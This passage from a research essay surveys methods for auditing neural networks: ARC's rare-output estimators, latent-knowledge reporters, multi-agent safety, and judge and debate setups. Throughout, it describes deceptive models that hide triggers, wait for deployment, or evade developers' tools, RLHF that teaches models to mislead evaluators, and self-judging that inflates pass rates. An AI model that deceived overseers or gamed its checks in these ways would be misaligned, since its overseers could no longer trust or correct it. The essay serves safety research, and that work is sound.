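Random sampling is a strong competitor because random inputs are usually representative. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator with a good enough explanation can always do at least as well. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every choice of weights an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, such that for any tolerance ε the estimator:

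- takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times;
- has an average squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- is mechanistic.

The second condition is the error that comes from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has to match 10,000 runs.

An explanation could meet these conditions by stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits each input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to give the average output over all x for a randomly chosen c, and a short explanation cannot list the answer for every c.

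The argument for the principle is that a large surprise must have a cause. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each x is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each pair is all 1s with probability 1/4, so an estimator that treats the pairs as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because both pairs include x₂. If an explanation includes this fact, the estimator can use it to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

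Some surprising behavior is due to chance. A circuit with 100 inputs might use only the first ten, and happen to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them. Given an explanation that the other 90 inputs don't matter, the estimator would ignore them and use its allotted time to check the 1,024 cases.

ARC admits that this bold conjecture, if true, would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategies, without having them play. Because the conjecture relies on the informal word "mechanistic", nobody can fully prove or refute it yet.

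### Results for networks with random weights

ARC's best results are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These networks consist only of layers of ordinary hidden units. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes an estimator that never runs an input through the network. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer. These statistics include averages, variances, covariances (how pairs of units vary together), and similar statistics for larger groups of units. Including larger groups makes the estimate more accurate but slower to compute.

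ARC proved that, for sufficiently wide networks of a fixed depth, the fastest version of its estimator needs fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor of about the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256 and with the same amount of computation, the estimator's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with four. With eight layers, the estimator was less accurate than sampling when it tracked groups of up to four units.

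The estimator's advantage was larger for rare events, in which an output unit passes a high threshold. With about as much compute as 5,695 random runs, it got within 30% of the true probability for events about 100 times too rare to expect in that many runs. It outperformed the other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare.

ARC also trained a small network to imitate another by lowering the estimated error instead of an error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimator's guarantees cover only random weights and training makes weights less random. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights were trained. It is also running a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with at least $100,000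 in prizes for better estimates on random networks.

So far, the estimator works well on untrained networks, but an auditor needs it to work on trained ones. ARC could not explain even a trained network with 432 parameters.

### Rare outputs of small language models

In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or English words, and tried to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with more than four billion runs for each model and kind of input. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most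 of these outputs even once.

Two of their methods used importance sampling, which draws more inputs from regions where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the oversampling. For example, an auditor of the approval network might draw only from the amounts 700 to 799. Each comes up ten times as often as before, so each wrong approval counts for 0.1 instead of 1. The amount 777 comes up once in 100 draws on average, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1 / 100 = 0.001. But an auditor who drew only from 400 to 499 would estimate 0.

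The other two methods used activations. The better one split each activation pattern into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real patterns into about four billion artificial ones. Counting how many of these would produce the rare token gave an estimate of its probability, even if the token never came up in a real run.

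The importance sampling methods did best, followed by the method that recombined activations. A simple bell-curve fit barely beat guessing a constant. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treated each input token separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that could account for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop methods based on activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the bad output. Training against its estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for such inputs and train on them. But some inputs are infeasible to find. For example, the function SHA-256 scrambles any input into a seemingly random string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output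 as random. Similarly, a model could misbehave only when given the prime factors of a particular enormous number that nobody knows how to factor.

The experiment was much easier than an audit in other ways. The tokens in each input were independent, and the behavior being predicted was a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, partly because the methods often returned 0. An auditor wouldn't know those probabilities.

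### Later estimates of rare behavior

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) avoided that adjustment by scoring methods with a measure that stays finite when an estimate is 0. They also replaced the independence assumption, which tended to make rare outputs look more common than they were. Their method breaks a very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely steps. If each step has a probability of 1/10 given the one before, nine steps have a combined probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and makes new variations of them.

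On similar small transformers, this method was less biased and generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it erred on the high side. Parulekar and Liu suggest that it may therefore be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. That seems right for a single check, because an overestimate can fail a model unnecessarily, while an underestimate can pass a model that should fail. But their new method still relies on an approximate distribution of activations, and training against it could produce activations that the approximation describes badly.

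Other researchers have studied whole answers, some of them from much larger models, but without calculating anything from the weights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the prompts most likely to elicit a behavior. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and of long or repetitive answers from ten open models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses rare outcomes over the many tokens a model may write in response to one fixed input.

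These methods give a developer useful numbers today, but extrapolation breaks ARC's rule. If a model has a trigger that shares nothing with the sampled prompts, even the most extreme of them give no information about it. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the newer work on random networks as the next step after the language-model experiments. ARC is therefore trying to get the method right on simple networks before returning to models people use.

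### Why training shouldn't exploit the estimator's errors

Step 4 of ARC's plan applies selection pressure to the estimate. If the estimator treats the three conditions in the earlier example as independent, but training has made them occur together, the model causes a catastrophe on one input in a million, a trillion times more often than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Training that only lowers the estimate could favor correlations that the estimator misses.

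ARC answers that training put the connection into the weights, so an algorithm that tracked the model through training should have recorded it. Once the connection is in the explanation, the estimate rises to one in a million, and training can lower it only by making catastrophes rarer. ARC expects the explanation to also contain whatever else the model learns about the world, including scientific facts that people don't know, so the estimate would account for plans that depend on those facts.

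This is weaker than the original argument. The coverage premise requires an account to be exactly right on every input, which leaves training no errors to exploit. ARC's estimate can be wrong, as long as it isn't systematically wrong in a direction that training favors. If an estimator never understated a model's failure rate by more than a factor of two, selection couldn't hide a larger error, and a model with an estimate of 10⁻¹² would fail on at most two in a trillion inputs. The matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee this for each model. It limits only the average error, so a few models could still have large errors, and a developer who trains thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the lowest estimate might pick one of them.

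ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle treats the developer's search over models as part of training. For every training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that has access to the training process and takes about as long to run. If the developer tries many models and keeps an unusual one, the explanation can include that fact. An audit based on this plan would therefore have to cover every round of retraining and every discarded candidate. Even then, the principle promises an explainer only for a training procedure that has already been specified, while a developer who trains against the estimate needs the explainer before training begins.

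The estimator also relies on its explanation being correct. Earlier, the auditor could accept an explanation from anyone because a check would catch a wrong one. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require the estimator to check its explanation, partly because a statement such as "this network is unusually unlucky" may be true but have no short proof. It considered a version with checking, which would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, or eight billion for Llama 3 8B. Without checking, an outside auditor has to trust whoever ran the explaining procedure.

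An estimate also depends on how likely each input is, unlike coverage, which includes every input. When all 1,000 amounts are equally likely, an exact estimate below 0.001 for the probability of a wrong approval proves that there are none. With 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, the estimate would have to be below 10⁻⁹⁴ to rule out a single trigger. A developer would have to accept some small rate, and users who look for harmful prompts can make them far more common than that rate suggests. ARC's scheme therefore includes a second search, for the distribution on which the model does worst, and trains the model against that distribution. To catch a model that waits for deployment to misbehave, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

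### Weights that nobody can read

The obfuscation described earlier, which most cryptographers believe is possible, would defeat an estimator that uses only the finished weights. An auditor could have every weight of an obfuscated network and still do no better than someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. For the approval network, the auditor would have to try amounts one by one until they reached 777.

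The hardness of verification leaves open whether the networks developers train have a structure that makes them easier to analyze, but a network that somebody had deliberately obfuscated would not be easier. ARC doesn't claim that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks. However, a deceptive model or one under strong selection pressure might become more obfuscated, and ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case.

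ARC therefore does not rely on the finished weights. In its paper on random networks, it says that analyzing trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably require access to the process that produced them. For example, a short program containing the game rules and the learning algorithm could exactly reproduce the weights of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, if it were given the random numbers used in training. But this program would take as long to run as the original training. ARC speculates that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

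If the explaining procedure takes as long as training, this reply doubles the computing bill, which ARC considers a small cost. The reply also works only for models with a recorded training history. An auditor given a downloaded model, or one whose weights were changed after training, would have no such record.

Hubinger's proposal is similar but relies on human understanding. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, he suspects that watching training may be the only way to discover the worst properties of a deceptive model. If researchers understood training well enough, they could see the model working out how to evade them before it had finished. He admits that training is also hard to guard against, since it can change a model's internals directly and uses far more computing power than the model does when it runs.

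### Evidence from watching training

There is some evidence that researchers can follow parts of the training process. The tech tree's main example is the "induction bump", a sudden change that Olsson and colleagues found in the training of almost all transformer language models. It happens when the model develops attention heads for induction, which means completing repeated patterns, a behavior Redwood had tested with causal scrubbing. Researchers could connect a change in the model's ability to a mechanism that had just formed. But this was one common mechanism that nobody had any reason to hide, and understanding it doesn't explain the other changes during the same training.

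ARC has less direct evidence. For the network with one wide hidden layer, it believes that an algorithm could build the needed explanation alongside training, but in late 2025 it was still working on how to turn the explanation into an estimate efficiently. It says that if simple examples remain hard to understand, that will be "a huge red flag". In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) pointed readers to a former ARC researcher's series on the difficulties of finding explanations and estimating low probabilities. ARC's 2026 overview says that the series predates much of what ARC now considers central.

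Nobody has yet shown that either kind of monitoring catches a model that training has pushed to hide something. Hubinger suggested a small experiment in this direction. Researchers could take a measure that identifies attention heads that copy text, train a small model until every head scores as a copying head, and then examine how the model works. The model might rely on copying alone, or it might do other things that the measure doesn't detect. With a complete record of the training, they could also check whether they would have noticed the difference as it arose.

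## From an exact account to the verdict "benign"

Suppose an auditor has an account of a language model that is correct about every part of the model on every input, and that was worked out afresh after the last round of retraining. Nobody has such an account yet. Suppose also that only one account fits the model, so nobody can pick the most convenient of several. The coverage and renewal premises then hold. The rest of the argument depends on the verdict premise, under which the auditor may call a model clean only if its computation is benign.

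An auditor can already reach this position with the harmful approval network, which approves every amount up to 100 dollars, plus 777. If a dishonest employee set up a 777-dollar payment to a friend, that approval is fraud. If 777 dollars is the monthly rent and a manager exempted it from the limit, the approval is a lawful exception. The network has the same 16 numbers either way, so the auditor can't tell which it is by studying them and has to ask the payments office.

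How much an auditor needs to know beyond the account depends on the verdict:

| Kind of property | Example | What the auditor needs besides the account | Does the argument go through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | "It never approves more than 100 dollars" | Nothing | Yes |
| Needs interpretation | "It is not deceptive" | A correct match between the computation and a human concept | Only if the match is correct |
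| Depends on surroundings | "Nobody can use it to extract 777 dollars" | An account of the tools, memory and other copies too | Only for the whole system |

An auditor can check a mechanical property by calculation. Two auditors who disagree about whether the network ever approves more than 100 dollars can redo the seven evaluations. Their opinions don't affect the result, so retraining can't produce a network that passes the check just because it looks good to them. Some claims about how a model reaches its answers are mechanical too, such as the claim that a lending model never uses the applicant's postcode.

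### What the model calls a diamond

Deception is harder to check because no weight or activation is labeled as deception. Even in the approval network, the weights don't show that n is a number of dollars, and the auditor knows this only because the developer said so.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the gap with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor receives a camera's video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose plans whose predicted video looks good. But a robber could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly.

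One remedy is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's activations. But people can label only the cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor itself represents about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool the person, which is when the reporter is needed. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

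An exact account doesn't remove this difficulty. Christiano and colleagues describe the predictor's knowledge as a Bayes net, a set of variables and the probabilities that relate them, and imagine giving people the whole net. A person's own net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". If the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, translation is easy, since someone can check the points until they find the diamond. But the best net for predicting videos might have no variables that correspond to familiar objects. People would then have a complete description of the predictor's knowledge but couldn't tell from it whether the diamond was safe.

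Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe. The right match between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once somebody found it, and finding it might take only a few years. But they wanted a procedure for recognizing the right match in any neural net, and they didn't have one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "alien concepts" as those that matter to a model's computation but that people can't understand even with good explanations. They argue that interpretability depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters to a model's behavior. They don't argue that the conjecture is true. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for concepts that machines have and people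 lack. A new word would let auditors discuss such a concept, but they would still have to decide whether a model is deceiving anyone when it uses the concept in a certain way.

If someone found the right match, checking that a model is "not deceptive" could become nearly as mechanical as checking the 100-dollar limit. The auditor could look for any case where the model represents one thing and reports another. The argument would then hold, but the auditor would have to find the match again after retraining, because the model's concepts might have changed.

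### Seven payments of 100 dollars and one of 77

Someone who wants 777 dollars from the benign approval network can request 100 dollars seven times and 77 dollars once. The network correctly approves each of the eight requests. An auditor with an exact account of the network would find no error in the network. The fault is in the software around it, which accepts eight requests from one person and keeps no running total. Eight copies of the network, each handling one request, would do the same damage.

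Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic explanations cover models, while "only systems behave". A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and other software picks the token, runs the tools and stores the memories. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, therefore treats safety as a property of a model working in a particular environment through a particular harness, the control layer that sets the model's tools, permissions and memory.

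Showing that each part of a system is benign doesn't show that the whole system is. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it together. The smallest example needs three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. For instance, if one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company, together they can leak the records. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that never call a dangerous program when they run alone, whatever their input, but do when they run together.

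A full account is better than a test of each agent alone, because it also covers the messages that one agent might receive from another. The auditor could see which message would lead an agent to call the dangerous program. But this wouldn't help with the eight payments, since no single request is wrong. The auditor would need an exact account of the network, the software and every copy, and a property of the whole system to check, such as a daily limit per person. The argument holds for that combination, but the auditor has to repeat the work whenever somebody adds a tool. The auditor still couldn't tell from any account of the system whether the recipient is a landlord or a thief.

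The same problem arises inside one model if the account of it is so long that many people must split the reading. A person who read about only one of the units p, q and r would have no reason to object. This is why ARC wants pieces that can't combine to produce a bad result. One approach is to require that the pieces be simple and independent of one another. The units p, q and r are simple, but they all depend on n, and the approval at 777 comes from how they combine.

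### Moving the spike to 500

Suppose the auditor can't reach the payments office and has to go by what looks normal. An approval at 777 looks like a back door, while an approval at 500 looks like a standing fee. The developer retrains the network, and the spike moves to 500. The auditor works out a new account, correctly finds that the network approves 500, and passes the network. The payment is as unauthorized as before, yet the coverage and renewal premises both hold.

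This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose each round of retraining moves the spike to a random amount above 100, and the auditor accepts only multiples of 100. Eight of the 899 possible amounts are multiples of 100, so the chance of a false pass is about 0.9% in one round and 59% over 100 rounds. Among exact accounts, retraining favors those the judge considers harmless, which can describe either benign models or harmful models whose harm the judge fails to recognize.

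A program's source code is a complete description of what it computes, so it gives some idea of how well people judge exact accounts. Wheeler notes in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* that code can look benign to human reviewers and still be malicious, based on contests in which programmers write such code on purpose.

Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, rewarded a model for programs that passed two simple tests, which roughly imitated the checks people make. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The training barely improved the programs, but the students approved more of them. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its programs that the students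 accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The students had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. They took slightly longer over the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. An auditor with months to work would probably do better, but would also have far more to read. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people much less often. This supports the case for mechanical verdicts, at least where somebody can define the right answer.

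AI judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school math problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy after training shrank to roughly 9 to 13 percentage points. There is a simple limit on this gap:

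pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy.

The number of wrong answers limits how many the judge can wrongly accept. In an audit, the limit is the share of candidate models that are harmful, so a flawed judge does the most damage when most candidates are harmful. Neither experiment used accounts of neural networks, and the math judges saw only questions and answers, not the computation behind the answers. But a judge of exact accounts also has to form an opinion, and the same kind of selection would act on that opinion.

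### Deciding in advance what to forbid

One reply is to judge only mechanical properties. Before looking at any network, the auditor asks the payments office which amounts above 100 it has authorized. If it has authorized none, a spike at 500 fails the audit just as a spike at 777 does.

But the verdict covers only what somebody thought to forbid, so the eight small payments would pass. Retraining can also favor models whose harm is missing from the list, which makes the list the proxy in Goodhart's law. For a language model, nobody knows how to write a complete list, or how to express "does not deceive" as a condition on activations.

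ARC's estimator replaces the human reader with an algorithm, but somebody still has to define what counts as a catastrophe. In ARC's 2026 overview, one of its researchers calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. One technical problem is to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that make the user think it has improved. ARC's idea of flagging outputs that look fine for an unusual reason might avoid part of this problem, but nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

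### Checking for long-range planning

The auditor could look for something the harm requires instead of the harm itself. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger calls this precursor checking. The example is a model that deceives its developers during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Such a model has to plan ahead, so developers could require that their models plan only a short way into the future. Hubinger proposed this mainly because a deceptive model might evade the developers' tools, whereas a check for planning could stop training before the model became deceptive. An exact account would prevent that kind of evasion, but an auditor might still find planning easier to define and recognize than deception.

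The method works only if the precursor is a necessary condition for the harm, as Hubinger points out. For the approval network, the auditor might decide that any exception to the limit requires p, q and r, and fail every network in which these units affect the output. This rule catches the spike wherever it moves. But if u and v switch on one dollar too late, at 101 and 102, the network approves 101 even though p, q and r don't affect the output. That network would pass the audit, and a developer who kept retraining could easily end up with it.

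Hubinger has a similar worry about planning. A model with a short horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself, and together they could behave much like one model with a long horizon. Ruling this out would require an argument about all the versions, which goes beyond the account of any one of them.

Precursor checking also rejects some benign models. If the payments office did authorize the 777-dollar rent, the network would need p, q and r to approve it. An assistant that manages a project for several months has to plan that far ahead. The more useful a precursor is for legitimate work, the more a developer loses by banning it, and the stronger the pressure to choose a weaker condition.

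### Larger judges, panels and debates

Making the judge larger helped little in Zhou's experiments. After self-play, a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, up from 57%. A panel of three judges from different model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. According to Zhou, the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so when one accepts a wrong answer, the others are likely to accept it too.

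*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies setups in which AI critics argue about an answer before a judge decides. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, at least 70% of the judges' remaining errors were accepting wrong answers, the kind of error that leads to false passes.

Changing the order of the judge's work made a much larger difference than changing the judge's size. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and then compare, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. A judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it does this no more often than it gets such problems wrong itself. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) finds that this defense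 is only as good as the judge's skill at the particular task, which doesn't simply increase with model size.

Committing first is harder in an audit than in a math test. A math problem has one right answer, but many different computations are benign, so a judge can't write down the right one and check for a match. The judge could instead write down what is forbidden, but this again limits the verdict to harms that somebody anticipated.

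Christiano and colleagues also considered giving human judges AI assistants that do research and explain what they find. Even assuming, as they did, that the assistants were honest, teaching people everything a model knows might take far more computation than training the model did. Their example is a security system that exploits a fact about transistors, unknown to any person, to corrupt a computer's memory. People might not recognize the attack even if they could see every action it involved.
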